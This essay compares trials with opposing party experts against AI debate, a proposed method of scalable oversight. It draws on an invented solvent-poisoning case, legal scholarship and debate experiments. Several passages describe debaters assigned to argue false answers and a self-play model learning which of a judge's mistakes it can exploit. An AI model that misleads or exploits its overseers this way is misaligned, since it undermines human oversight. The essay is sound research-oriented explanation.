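# Courtroom battles of experts as a precedent for AI debate

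## How a trial with opposing experts and an AI debate are built

AI debate is a proposed way to train and check AI systems on questions that their human supervisors cannot answer unaided. Two AI systems argue for their answers, a person or a weaker AI model decides which one to believe, and the training process rewards the winner. Common-law courts (those in England and in countries whose law descends from England's, such as the United States) have long settled technical disputes in a similar way. Each side hires its own experts, and a jury or a trial judge without scientific training chooses between them. Lawyers, economists and psychologists have studied whether this kind of contest brings out the truth or mostly rewards persuasiveness, so courts are the closest thing AI debate has to a track record. How useful that record is depends on how similar the two contests are.

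### One trial, two toxicologists

In an invented case, Ruth Keller has kidney disease after fifteen years of stripping varnish with a solvent in a furniture workshop, and she sues the solvent's manufacturer. Her lawyers call a toxicologist, Dr Adams, who tells the jurors, none of whom has studied toxicology, that the solvent damages kidneys in rats and that Keller breathed in enough of it to explain her illness. The company calls another toxicologist, Dr Brandt, who says that the rats received doses far above anything in a workshop and that Keller's high blood pressure is the more likely cause. Both experts have doctorates and long lists of publications, and each is paid by the side that called them.

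Louisiana State University's law school considers complex disputes over scientific or statistical evidence the greatest weakness of the American way of trying cases. Its examples include claims that a drug or biomaterial is toxic.

Keller's trial follows *adversarial procedure*: the opposing parties find, choose and present the evidence, and a passive third party decides. Lawyers call whoever decides what happened the *fact-finder*, which here is the jury and in a trial without a jury is the trial judge. In *McNeil v. Wisconsin* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court said that a system is adversarial when the judge decides on the facts and arguments that the parties bring and does not run the investigation. The Court added that having lawyers does not make a system adversarial, since defendants in the criminal courts of continental Europe ordinarily have them too. Keller's jury therefore hears what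 the two sides choose to bring. If a study followed four thousand furniture workers for twenty years and got a muddled result that helps neither side, the jurors may never learn that it exists.

Adams and Brandt are *party experts*, each chosen and paid by one side. After Adams has testified, the company's lawyer can *cross-examine* her, questioning her to test or discredit what she said. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), which sets out the rules on proof in American federal courts, ordinarily allows leading questions at this stage ("You never measured the air in that workshop, did you?"). The lawyer may also ask about anything that affects her credibility. Under Rule 705, an expert may state an opinion without first disclosing the data behind it, unless the judge orders otherwise, but the opponent can make her disclose the data on cross-examination. This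 leaves much of the checking to the opponent, who has the strongest reason to find a fault.

German courts would handle the dispute differently. They are a standard example of *inquisitorial procedure*, in which an official, usually the trial judge, directs the investigation and questions the witnesses. According to the German entry in the European e-Justice Portal's *Find an expert*, the court appoints and instructs the expert. The parties may propose names, and if they agree on someone, the court must accept their choice. Keller could still hire Adams as a private expert, whose report would serve to challenge the official one. The judge and the parties could all ask questions, but there would be no cross-examination. The court need not follow its expert's opinion, although it is often crucial to the judgment.

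Adversarial and inquisitorial procedures differ by degree, and Keller's trial is near the adversarial end. Sklansky, in *Anti-Inquisitorialism*, points out that lawyers do not agree on what makes a procedure inquisitorial. American trial judges may call and question witnesses, and under Rule 706 they may also appoint an expert who works for neither side. Both parties may cross-examine this *court-appointed expert*, and in most civil cases they share the fee as the judge directs. Judges seldom appoint one. The committee that drafted the rule already described appointments as relatively infrequent in the notes printed with the U.S. Code's *Rule 706* (2012), and two decades later Cecil and Willging (1993), in *Court-Appointed Experts*, were still asking judges why. The encyclopedia entry *Adversary System* records a dispute over how active a judge can become before the advocates lose their incentive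 to fight.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, started from a difficulty in training AI systems. People can train a system by showing it what to do, or by scoring what it does. Neither works when a person cannot tell a good output from a bad one, for instance because an answer contains a flaw too subtle to notice. Researchers use the name *scalable oversight* for ways in which a weaker overseer can judge the work of a more capable AI system. The three, all then at the AI company OpenAI, proposed to set a second AI system looking for the flaws. Their game has five parts:

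1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. One suggested instruction is to choose whichever debater said the most useful true thing.
5. The game is *zero-sum*: whatever one debater gains the other loses, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

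Their illustration is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would pick Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she should lose, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. A debater can also win by showing a flaw in *one* of the opponent's arguments, even if the opponent made several. In a trial, by contrast, Dr Adams could lose the exchange about rats and still persuade the jury with the rest of her evidence.

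The debaters learn by *self-play*, the method behind the strongest Go programs. A single model argues both sides of many debates, and training makes it more likely to produce the kinds of statement that won. Using one model for both sides also keeps the debaters equally strong, which Irving and colleagues wanted because a much stronger debater might tell lies that the weaker one could not refute. People don't have time to judge all these debates, so the proposal includes another model that learns to predict human verdicts and judges most of them instead.

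After training, the system can give its opening answer without a debate. The hope is that it has learned to give answers that would have survived an opponent. In court, Keller wants the verdict itself, whereas a verdict in AI debate matters mainly for what it teaches the debaters. The scheme rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

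Debaters may say false things, but the design needs some evidence that they cannot fake. Two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin. OpenAI built a small game to try this out with people. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, which the judge cannot see, and each player may reveal one true pixel during the argument. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the debaters had read a short story that the judge had not. A debater could write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations, which the software marked as verbatim. The judge could therefore trust that the quotations were accurate, but not that the debater had interpreted them correctly.

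The same researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues to the judge with no opponent and is assigned at random to defend the right answer or the wrong one. They doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge could receive as much text per round as in a debate. In Keller's case, only one toxicologist would testify, and the jurors would know that a coin toss had decided which side the toxicologist argued.

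Consultancy is a deliberately harsh baseline. Michael and colleagues describe it as a worst-case version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which people rate a model's outputs and the model is trained to get high ratings. Raters who cannot tell true answers from plausible ones will reward plausibility. But an ordinary model may well be right more than half the time, and a consultant is designed not to be. Consultancy also differs from inquisitorial procedure, although both use a single expert, because a consultant always has a side to defend and a German court's expert does not. An experiment in which debate beats consultancy therefore shows the value of adding an opponent to a partisan expert. It doesn't show how debate would compare with a neutral expert, which is the comparison that critics of party experts care about.

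### How the parts correspond

OpenAI drew the parallel with courts when it first presented debate to the public. In the announcement, *AI safety via debate* (3 May 2018), Amodei and Irving wrote that a person might be able to tell which agent has the better argument even when both agents understand the problem better than the person does. They described this as "similar to expert witnesses arguing to convince a jury". Irving and colleagues were more guarded in the paper, where they noted that lawyers, unlike their debaters, cannot choose what to argue for. They still thought the analogy useful, because experts in court explain details to judges and juries who lack their knowledge. They wrote that knowing when legal arguments reach the truth would help in designing debates.

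| | Trial with party experts | AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the sides? | The dispute fixes them, and each party looks for an expert who supports its case | In the 2018 proposal each debater picks its own answer; in the experiments of Michael and colleagues chance assigns one debater the right answer and the other the wrong one |
| Who pays? | Each party pays its own expert, normally win or lose | Nobody pays a fee; training rewards the debater that the judge believes |
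| What counts as evidence? | Sworn testimony, documents and objects that the trial judge admits | Statements that may be false, plus pieces of the source material that debaters cannot falsify |
| Who decides? | A jury, or a trial judge sitting alone | A person, or a model that predicts what a person would decide |
| Does the contest repeat? | Once per dispute, apart from appeals and retrials, though lawyers and experts return in other cases | Over and over during training |
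| Does anyone learn the right answer? | Rarely | In experiments, yes; on questions beyond human reach, probably not |

The most important difference is probably that AI debaters can choose their sides. Dr Brandt cannot decide that the solvent did it and still win the case for the company. A debater in the 2018 design can give the true answer from the outset, and if both debaters do so, no one argues for a falsehood. Experiments remove most of this freedom, which makes them closer to a courtroom than the proposal is. Researchers who want to know whether judges can spot a falsehood need someone to defend one. Irving and colleagues also fixed one honest player and one liar in their own first test.

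The incentives also differ. A party's expert normally receives a fee whatever the jury decides, while the client gains or loses by the verdict. An AI debater fills the roles of client, lawyer and expert witness, and its training rewards only winning. If the incentive to win distorts testimony, it acts on an AI debater directly rather than through a client and lawyer.

Keller's jurors also hear only one case, so whatever Brandt's lawyers learn about those particular people is of little use afterwards. A model in self-play argues before the same judge, or the same imitation of a judge, thousands of times, so it has many chances to learn which refutations work and which of the judge's mistakes it can count on.

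### What trials are for, and what nobody can check

Courts have aims besides finding the truth, which limits them as a precedent for AI debate. Rule 102 of the Federal Rules of Evidence names "ascertaining the truth" and a just determination as ends, and it also requires courts to treat the parties fairly and avoid unjustifiable expense and delay. Some rules exclude evidence that could help establish the facts. Suppose the company changed the solvent's formula a year after Keller fell ill. Rule 407 would bar her lawyers from using the change to prove that the old product was defective. The usual defence is that companies would otherwise put off making their products safer. Suppose the company also offered her money to drop the case. Rule 408 would bar her from using the offer to prove her claim, since few defendants would make offers if juries heard about them.

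Once the appeals are over, the verdict binds Keller and the company, with narrow exceptions, even if a much better study of the solvent comes out five years later. Such finality would be strange in science, but it makes sense in a court because people go there to end a dispute.

The developers of an AI debate have few such reasons to keep a relevant fact from the judge, apart from the limit on length. So when a court gets the facts wrong, the cause may be a rule meant to encourage settlements or save time, rather than the use of opposing experts. Similarly, people's acceptance of verdicts is poor evidence that the verdicts are correct.

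The harder limit is that hardly anyone can check whether the jury was right. If the jury finds for Keller, there is no answer key to show whether the solvent damaged her kidneys, and it may be impossible to know. An appeal does not settle the question, because appeal judges mostly look for legal errors and do not try the facts again. DNA tests occasionally show that a jury convicted the wrong person, but only in the minority of cases where somebody kept a usable sample. Those cases don't give an error rate for trials in general, least of all for civil trials about chemicals. There is no figure for how often juries pick the right expert, so trials can't provide an overall accuracy estimate for AI debate.

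Debate experiments do produce scores, because the researchers choose questions with known answers. Michael and colleagues asked their debaters how sound the official answers were, and estimated from the replies that a perfect judge would match the answer key only about 92.5% of the time. They also showed everyone the official answer after each debate so that judges could learn from their mistakes, but warned that such feedback might be missing when people use debate in practice. Judges of an AI debate on a question that no human can answer would lack that feedback, as Keller's jury did. Legal researchers who want a score likewise have to stage mock trials in which they already know the answer.

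## The case that opposing advocates bring out the truth

Lawyers who defend adversarial procedure cannot point to a record of correct verdicts, because trials have no known right answers to check verdicts against. They argue instead from how people investigate and judge. The best-known version of the argument is in a 1958 report on lawyers' professional duties, which the legal philosopher Lon Fuller and the lawyer John Randall signed as chairmen of a joint conference of American lawyers and law schools. Freedman (1998) reprints its central passage in *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System* and thinks the great majority of American lawyers and judges agree with it.

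### Settling too early on a familiar theory

Fuller and Randall worried about having the same person investigate a dispute and decide it. Without a provisional theory of what happened, that person can't tell which testimony is relevant. The first theory to come to mind is usually a familiar one, and even a patient and fair investigator can then pay more attention to facts that fit it than to facts that don't. Fuller and Randall described this as a natural tendency to "judge too swiftly in terms of the familiar", and they thought an adversarial hearing was the only effective remedy. If two advocates run the inquiry, the decider doesn't need an early theory, and hearing two competing accounts keeps the decider from settling on one before the details are in.

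Suppose a judge, working alone, investigated the cause of Ruth Keller's kidney disease. Her medical file shows years of high blood pressure, a common cause of kidney damage, so the judge has a plausible explanation from the start. The judge might still ask about the solvent, but perhaps only as a formality. If Keller has a lawyer and a toxicologist, two people are paid to keep the solvent under consideration.

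Mirjan Damaška, a law professor trained in Yugoslavia, doubted much of the American case for adversarial procedure but accepted this part of it. In *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975), he pointed out that a judge who questions witnesses must know something about the case beforehand, and so works from a file summarising their likely testimony. The judge forms hypotheses from the file, asks questions influenced by them, and becomes more receptive to answers that fit. Judges know about this danger, which reduces it somewhat. Freedman also cites Boštjan Zupančič, who clerked for investigating magistrates in Ljubljana and thought that nobody could stay impartial after opening a file that held only a police report and a prosecutor's request.

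Evidence from working courts is thinner. Freedman cites Benjamin Kaplan, who in 1960 called the search for facts in German civil courts "neither broad nor vigorous" and concluded that American procedure put more relevant evidence before the court. He also cites Abraham Goldstein and Martin Marcus, who reported in 1977 that magistrates in France, Italy and Germany mostly relied on police files, and that probing trials took place only in the few cases with an active defence lawyer. John Langbein and Lloyd Weinreb, two American admirers of continental procedure, replied that Goldstein and Marcus had badly misdescribed it. Freedman found it ironic that these critics of adversarial procedure had used an adversarial attack to correct a scholarly investigation, but that doesn't settle who was right about Europe.

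*An Outsider's View of Common Law Evidence* (Park, 1998) gives a different reason to distrust a lone investigator. A judge who investigates actively has obvious advantages if judges are unbiased, hard-working and not swayed by influential friends. Anyone who doubts that judges are like this may prefer to let the parties gather and present the evidence, even if accurate verdicts are all that matter. AI developers are in a similar position. Asking a single expert model would be simpler than staging a debate, but they would need to be sure that the model was neutral.

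### Two motives, and a decider who can follow

Freedman separates Fuller's argument, which concerns the mind of the decider, from one of his own about the motives of the advocates. A lawyer who wants to win will look for everything that helps the client, so two opposing lawyers should between them find all the parts of the story. Markus, in *A Theory of Trial Advocacy*, similarly suggests that in disputes between people, neutral investigators have weaker motives to succeed than adversaries do. (Economists have since modelled when self-interest is enough to make parties disclose what they know.)

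The same motive leads each side to hide evidence. Nance, in *Missing Evidence*, considers it uncontroversial that parties collect evidence and then leave out whatever doesn't support them. The controversial claim, in his view, is that the rivalry between them, together with legal tools for obtaining each other's evidence, makes up for this. Rivalry and these tools may not bring out the muddled study of four thousand furniture workers, because neither Keller nor the company wants to present it.

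Defenders put most of their trust in cross-examination. John Henry Wigmore, the leading American scholar of evidence law in the early twentieth century, called it "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Wigmore also admitted that a skilful cross-examiner can make truth look like falsehood, and Langbein later dismissed the praise as an article of faith. *Adversarial disclosure with cross examination* reports that there is no theory of how cross-examination works and little empirical evidence. The English barrister Leslie Thomas gives reasons to doubt it in *Which is better* (2023). Cross-examiners often try to catch witnesses in contradictions, but honest people have poor memories for dates, sequences and exact words. How well a witness holds up also depends on practice. If Dr Brandt has testified in a hundred trials and Dr Adams in none, Brandt will probably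 look better under questioning, regardless of whether the solvent damages kidneys.

The U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless gave cross-examination a central place in its leading decision on scientific experts, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993). Two children with birth defects and their parents had sued over an anti-nausea drug that the mothers took during pregnancy. The manufacturer warned that a looser rule on expert testimony would let pseudoscience mislead juries. Justice Blackmun answered that this was too pessimistic about juries and the adversary system. Cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful instruction on the burden of proof, he wrote, "are the traditional and appropriate means of attacking shaky but admissible evidence". The same decision told trial judges to screen scientific testimony for admissibility before a jury hears it, so the Court did not rely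 on the opposing side alone to expose bad science.

The prospect of an opponent can also improve evidence before a case reaches court. Freedman cites an example from the law professor John Mitchell, in which defence lawyers in one community's drug cases kept pointing out that the prosecution had only one police officer's word. After four acquittals, the police began to back up their drug purchases with hidden transmitters and marked money. This is an anecdote, but it is probably the closest legal parallel to the hope that debate training will improve answers even when no opponent is present.

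The defence as a whole has three premises:

1. Each side has a motive to search for evidence that helps it.
2. Each side has a motive to expose the other's errors, and the knowledge to find them.
3. The decider can follow the exposure, and gives it about the weight it deserves.

If the third premise is false, the first two can do harm, because the same motives will lead each side to look for whatever persuades and to discredit sound testimony as well as unsound. AI debate depends mainly on the second and third premises. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, for example, both debaters had read the whole story before they began, so neither had to find new evidence.

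### The North Carolina experiments

In the early 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker, both at the University of North Carolina, began to test these claims in the laboratory. Their 1972 experiment with Allan Lind tested Fuller's argument. College students had to decide whether a man in an invented case acted in lawful self-defence when he answered an assault in a tavern with force. They heard fifty short statements of fact, chosen so that twenty-five suggested he had acted lawfully and twenty-five that he hadn't. Half of the students had first heard about other cases in which similar conduct was mostly unlawful, which led them to expect guilt.

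The researchers then varied who presented the facts. In the adversarial version, a student at a table marked "prosecution" read the damaging facts and another at a table marked "defense" read the rest. In the other version, one person read all fifty, still sorted into two groups. Among students with no implanted expectation, the format made no significant difference to the verdicts. Among those who expected guilt, significantly more found the man guilty when a single person read the facts. In a 1977 review of Thibaut and Walker's book on the experiments, Diamond and Zeisel suggested that people expect advocates to be partial and discount what they say, but listen less critically to a single presenter who seems balanced.

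The single presenter here laid out both sides, so this was a more demanding comparison than consultancy, where the consultant argues for only one answer. Adding a second presenter helped only the deciders who were biased at the start.

Damaška thought that even this was less relevant to truth-finding than it looked. Nobody had established the correct verdict, so the students who followed their bias may have been right. The students also only listened in both versions, whereas an inquisitorial judge questions the witnesses, so neither version included the lone investigator Fuller had worried about. They were given established facts, so the exercise was more like hearing closing speeches than weighing testimony. The case was also exactly balanced, and Damaška compared the students to Buridan's donkey, stuck between two equal haystacks until something pushes it. He accepted a narrower finding,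 that in close cases two people summing up established facts counteract an expectation of guilt better than one does. Freedman conceded that such criticisms destroyed the study's usefulness but added that Fuller could still be right.

Damaška also proposed a better test. Researchers would film a staged crime, show the film to witnesses and list everything visible in it. Some judges would question the witnesses themselves, and others would listen while opposing lawyers questioned them. The researchers would then check each judge's findings against the list.

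Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, studied the lawyers rather than the decider. They had 104 first-year law students act as lawyers in a similar case, in which a man named Adams had stabbed his friend Zemp with a piece of glass after Zemp knocked him down. Each student had five opportunities to buy facts with points, which the students believed would partly determine their pay. Each new fact cost more points than the last, as the later stages of a real investigation cost more. Half of the students were "client-centered": their pay also depended partly on a favourable verdict. The others were "court-centered" and were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The researchers told each student which kind of opponent to expect and controlled whether 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the facts each student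 found were favourable.

| Share of facts favouring the student's side | Facts bought, both lawyers court-centered | Facts bought, both lawyers client-centered |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 19.0 | 27.5 |
| 50% | 21.6 | 19.6 |
| 75% | 23.5 | 17.0 |

Client-centered students searched significantly harder than court-centered ones only when the early facts went against them. This supports the argument from motive, as Freedman said, but only for the side that is losing. Lind and colleagues wrote that the wish to win did not produce a more vigorous search in general. The extra searching also did not bring more facts to the judge. When the evidence was lopsided, a pair of client-centered students presented about 18 different facts and a pair of court-centered students about 20, which was not a reliable difference.

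The two pairs differed more in what they presented. Court-centered students passed on roughly the mix of facts they had found, while client-centered students left out almost everything that hurt their client. When the evidence was even, the omissions of two client-centered students balanced out, and the judge still got an even mix. When it was split 25–75, the judge got about 36–64, mostly because the student on the weaker side bought more facts. A quarter of that student's 27.5 facts is about 7, and three quarters of the other student's 17 is about 13, so if each presented only the favorable ones, the split would be roughly 35–65. If both students had bought the same number of facts, one-sided presentation would have left the proportions unchanged.

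A partisan facing a court-centered lawyer did better still, making an even case look 60–40. Partisans were slightly more forthcoming when they faced another partisan. On an index where 1 means completely one-sided and 0 means faithful to what the student found, their scores fell from about 0.95 to 0.85. Freedman thinks having an opponent made them more candid. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that lawyers prefer to reveal bad facts before the other side can. Lind and colleagues suggested that students who badly wanted to win mistook unfavourable facts for favourable ones, and they found some support for this in their questionnaire.

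Diamond and Zeisel also doubted that the extra investigation would happen in real legal practice. Each student had one case, whereas a busy lawyer with an unpromising case may settle it and work on a better one. This objection has less force for AI debaters, which have no other clients.

### When a lopsided case looks close

Critics can use the main 1973 result against adversarial procedure. If the evidence really favors one side three to one, a judge who hears it as less than two to one gets a less accurate picture than the court-centered students would have given. Lind and colleagues conceded in a footnote that when the facts found represent the whole case accurately, adversarial procedure will understate the stronger side's claim.

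They replied that the first facts found may not be representative, a problem they called "sampling error", borrowing the term from statistics. Neutral investigators who stop once they feel confident will pass the error on to the judge, but a lawyer who is losing has a reason to keep looking. Damaška was more cautious, writing only that problems of sampling error might differ greatly between the two kinds of procedure.

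Both points are sound, and the experiment gives no basis for choosing between them. It fixed the proportion of favourable facts, so the students never had a misleading first impression to correct. Suppose three quarters of the studies that lawyers can find conclude that the solvent Keller used is harmless. If it is harmless, her lawyers' extra effort makes a weak claim look stronger than it is. If those studies were merely the easiest to find, perhaps because the manufacturer paid for them, the same effort brings the jury closer to the truth. AI debate balances the two sides even more, since equal length limits give both answers the same space however lopsided the evidence is. A debate judge therefore has to decide on the quality of the arguments and can learn little from their number.

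### Fairness and accuracy

The clearest results in favour of adversarial procedure concern fairness. In one experiment that Diamond and Zeisel describe, participants were accused of business espionage, and the researchers led some to believe they were guilty and others that they were innocent. Both the accused and the observers preferred the adversarial trial. Students in the United States, England, France and Germany also chose it over the alternatives. Freedman reports another study in which people rated procedures, and those who did not know which side of a dispute they would be on favoured the adversarial one even more strongly than those who did.

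None of these experiments measured whether verdicts were correct, and the features people liked need not make verdicts more accurate. Participants' satisfaction rose by about the same amount when there were two lawyers instead of one, when the lawyer sided with the client, and when the client had chosen the lawyer. For observers, only the second lawyer made a difference. Choosing one's own lawyer may well matter to a person on trial, but it seems unlikely to help a jury understand toxicology. *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar summary of the wider literature: people often perceive adversarial procedure as fairer, while inquisitorial procedure is more strongly oriented towards finding the truth, and both depend heavily on local rules and practice.

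Thibaut and Walker themselves came to separate the two aims, in the theory that is the starting point for Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*. In 1978 they distinguished disputes about what is true from disputes in which the parties' interests conflict. When interests conflict and the aim is a just division, they recommended letting the parties control the evidence. For questions of truth, they preferred a neutral third party who controls both the investigation and the decision.

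## The case for neutral investigators and neutral experts

By the time Thibaut and Walker came to prefer a neutral investigator, lawyers in common-law countries had been complaining for most of a century that trials leave technical questions to experts whom the parties choose and to jurors who can't judge between them.

### How experts came to work for the parties

English courts once got specialist knowledge by filling a jury with people who had relevant experience, or by calling in their own skilled advisers, whose advice they could follow or ignore. Experts called by the parties gradually replaced both. Lawyers often trace the modern practice to *Folkes v Chadd* (1782), a case about whether an embankment had caused the harbour at Wells, in Norfolk, to silt up. One side called John Smeaton, a leading civil engineer, who thought it had not. Courts ordinarily wanted witnesses to report what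 they had seen, and the trial judge refused to hear Smeaton's opinion. Lord Mansfield ruled that the jury should have heard it, because only people who had studied harbours could explain why this one was filling up.

In 1901 Learned Hand, then a young lawyer and later an eminent American judge, argued that history explained this arrangement but did not justify it. An ordinary witness tells jurors what happened. An expert tells them how things work, such as what a given dose of solvent does to a kidney, which they can't check against their own experience. When two experts disagree, the jurors must settle a question they needed experts to answer. Saks (2023) calls this the "expert dilemma" and points out that judges share it, since a trial judge must separate sound testimony from unsound but usually knows no more toxicology than the jurors do. Saks thinks that relying on which witness seems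 credible is more of an illusion than a solution.

Hand proposed that a board of experts, or a single expert, called by neither side, should tell the jury which general propositions in the field applied to the case. The jurors would decide everything else. In Ruth Keller's trial, the board might say that the solvent can damage human kidneys above a certain exposure, and the jurors would decide how much of it she had breathed in. But some questions about Keller herself, such as whether the solvent or high blood pressure made her ill, also take a toxicologist or a kidney specialist to answer.

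### Fighting and finding the truth

Jerome Frank, a federal appeals judge, extended the complaint from experts to trials as a whole. In *Courts on Trial* (1949), he contrasted a "truth" theory of trials with a "fight" theory, under which a court learns the facts best when each side tries as hard as it can to win. Frank accepted that zealous lawyers sometimes turn up evidence that a calmer inquiry would miss. But he thought they also put much of their energy into keeping facts from the court, for instance by coaching their own witnesses and unsettling honest ones on the other side. He compared this to throwing pepper in a surgeon's eyes during an operation. In *The value of truth*, Bankowski (2018) calls the book a "slashing attack" on adversarial methods and notes that Frank wanted law students to study trial courts, where the fact-gathering happens, rather than appeal courts.

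A generation later, Frankel (1975) made a similar case in *The Search for Truth*, after nine years as a federal trial judge in New York. An advocate's business, he wrote, is "to win if possible without violating the law". If two sides disagree about whether a driver passed a red light, one of them is wrong, so a good many lawyers are trying cases they can win only if the truth doesn't come out. Without lying, they can avoid listening to a client's awkward tape recordings, ask questions that stop just short of the damaging answer, or shop for an agreeable expert. Frankel accepted that a litigator's techniques expose dishonest witnesses, but thought them about equally dangerous to honest ones. He also observed that historians, geographers and doctors look for facts without using the adversarial method.

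Frankel acknowledged that his general claims were neither quantified nor tightly documented, and that they rested on introspection, observation, reading and conversations with other judges. His account is therefore an insider's impression, although he had been an advocate himself.

Frankel drafted a rule that would require lawyers, unless a legal privilege applied, to disclose relevant evidence they did not intend to use, correct misleading statements by their own clients and witnesses, and ask questions designed to bring out the whole truth. If either side's lawyers in Keller's case knew about the muddled study of four thousand furniture workers, they would have to disclose it. Frankel conceded that the disclosure provision might be "visionary or outrageous, or both". He also asked why a client would pay for a lawyer whose loyalties were divided between the client and the truth.

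An easier reform would be to let judges ask more questions. Frankel favoured this at first, but experience changed his mind. An American judge comes to the trial without having investigated anything, so the judge's questions may expose one side's secret and leave the other's hidden, or pursue an idea that the lawyers have already looked into and dropped. Frankel called such a judge a "blind and blundering intruder", though he admitted that Charles Wyzanski, a trial judge he greatly admired, had moved in the opposite direction. If Frankel was right, a more active judge is of little use without an investigation to work from, and he suspected that American lawyers had dismissed the European file too quickly. The Australian judge Ray Finkelstein, whose criticisms of civil trials Thomas reports, wants judges to have primary control over the questioning of witnesses and courts to control the appointment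 of experts.

### Langbein's German advantage

The best-known argument for the European alternative is John Langbein's 1985 article on what he called the German advantage in civil procedure. He acknowledged that German courts are partly adversarial. The judge gathers the evidence, but the lawyers still argue about the law and suggest witnesses and lines of inquiry.

Langbein thought party experts had two faults, which have different remedies. One is that lawyers choose experts for their opinions. Suppose nine toxicologists in ten think the solvent harmless at the doses found in workshops. Keller's lawyers can keep calling toxicologists until they find one who disagrees, and the jury will see one expert on each side. Everyone involved may be sincere. Langbein added that measured, impartial experts are the least likely to be hired, because their testimony helps neither side much.

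The other fault is that experts hired by a lawyer come under pressure to take that lawyer's side. Langbein, who had served as an expert witness, described a subtle pressure to join the team by hiding doubts and playing down the weak parts of the case. He reported that American trial lawyers called their experts "saxophones" because the lawyer plays the tune. Researchers have since measured how far payment shifts expert opinion. Langbein made a similar complaint about ordinary witnesses, whom American lawyers rehearse before trial. German lawyers have little contact with witnesses beforehand, since a judge would distrust testimony that a lawyer had prepared. *Witness Coaching und Adversary System* (Timmerbeil, 2004), which compares the two countries' civil courts, agrees that German lawyers do not coach witnesses and that German judges appoint most of the experts.

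A German judge appointing a toxicologist in Keller's case would often choose from an official list or from people who had done good work for the court before. Both sides would receive the expert's written report in time to criticise it. According to a practice guide from the Foundation of the International Association of Defense Counsel, the expert then generally attends the hearing, where the parties can bring their own experts to help with the questioning. If Keller had already filed a report by Dr Adams, the court's expert would have to consider it. An unconvinced judge could order a second opinion. This arrangement removes the incentive to shop for a favourable expert and still lets the parties object, though Adams would have a much smaller role than she has before an American jury.

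### What the critics said

American scholars soon replied to Langbein, but few addressed whether German courts get the facts right more often. In 1987, Samuel Gross accepted much of the comparison and argued that inefficient litigation can have value, because expensive trials encourage people to resolve disputes elsewhere. That benefit, if real, doesn't help an AI developer who wants correct answers. Ronald Allen and several colleagues complained in 1988 that Langbein had offered too many generalities and too few details about what German courts do. Langbein defended himself the same year, but neither side had error rates for either country.

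A more direct objection is Fuller's worry that an investigator will settle too early on a familiar theory. Langbein took it seriously. He answered that German lawyers can see which way the judge is leaning and press for whatever the judge has neglected, and that a dissatisfied party could at that time have the facts heard again on appeal. His answer depends on lawyers being willing to press the judge in this way.

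Research on French criminal cases suggests that official supervision of the police can be weak. Thomas cites Jacqueline Hodgson, who studied the prosecutors who oversee most police investigations in France. Each supervised tens of cases at a time from an office, mostly by reading the file after the police had done their work. They dropped obviously weak cases, but Hodgson found no real guarantee that the evidence in the rest was reliable. The prosecutors tolerated pressure on suspects to tell "the truth", by which they usually meant a confession. When suspects in one area were arriving in court with blood on them, the prosecutor told the police that this looked bad but did not ask how it had happened.

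Thomas warns that this research is two decades old and covers one country. It also concerns criminal suspects, who are much more at the mercy of an investigator than the parties to a German civil case. Still, these officials adopted the police's theory of what happened even though they had a duty to look for the truth.

### Why American judges rarely appoint experts

American federal judges could try part of Langbein's remedy without a new law, because Rule 706 allows them to appoint their own experts. Cecil and Willging surveyed all 537 active federal trial judges in 1988, and 431 replied. Only 86 of them, or 20 per cent, had ever appointed an expert, and slightly more than half of those had done so just once. The researchers estimated that all these judges together had made about 225 appointments in their whole time on the bench, while federal courts completed more than nine thousand civil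 trials in a single year.

Most of the judges did not object to the idea. Of those who answered the question, 87 per cent said that a court-appointed expert could be helpful in at least some kinds of case. Cecil and Willging asked 81 judges why appointments were nevertheless so rare, and the judges could give more than one reason:

| Reason | Judges who gave it (of 81) |
|---|---|
| Few cases are unusual enough to need one | 50 |
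| Respect for the adversarial system | 39 |
| Difficulty of finding a suitable neutral expert | 14 |
| Difficulty of getting the expert paid | 14 |
| Judges notice the need too late | 13 |
| Judges do not know the procedure well | 11 |

The parties seldom asked for a neutral expert either. Of 61 judges who said whose idea it was, 54 said it was their own. One judge said that if he were a lawyer in private practice, he would now use the procedure, because offering to accept any neutral expert is a powerful way to show confidence in a case. Lawyers who expect a neutral expert to disagree with them have an incentive to avoid one.

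No later survey of this kind is as widely cited, but courts still do not seem to appoint neutral experts often. Sidak (2013), who had served as a damages expert for Judge Richard Posner, described the practice as rare in *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts*. The chapter *Court-Appointed Experts Under Fed. R. Evid. 706* reports that federal courts are generally reluctant to appoint such experts, though their use is growing in bankruptcy cases.

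In one case from the 1988 survey, a neutral expert's advice led to evidence that neither side's experts had produced. The plaintiffs in a class action said that a planned school for children with multiple handicaps would stand on a seismic fault. Outstanding experts on both sides contradicted each other bitterly. The judge could have ruled against the plaintiffs for failing to prove their claim, but the defendants had refused access for the tests that might have proved it. He instead appointed an expert, who recommended specific tests. The court ordered the tests, which ruled out the danger, and construction went ahead. Cross-examining the two sides' experts would not have produced this evidence.

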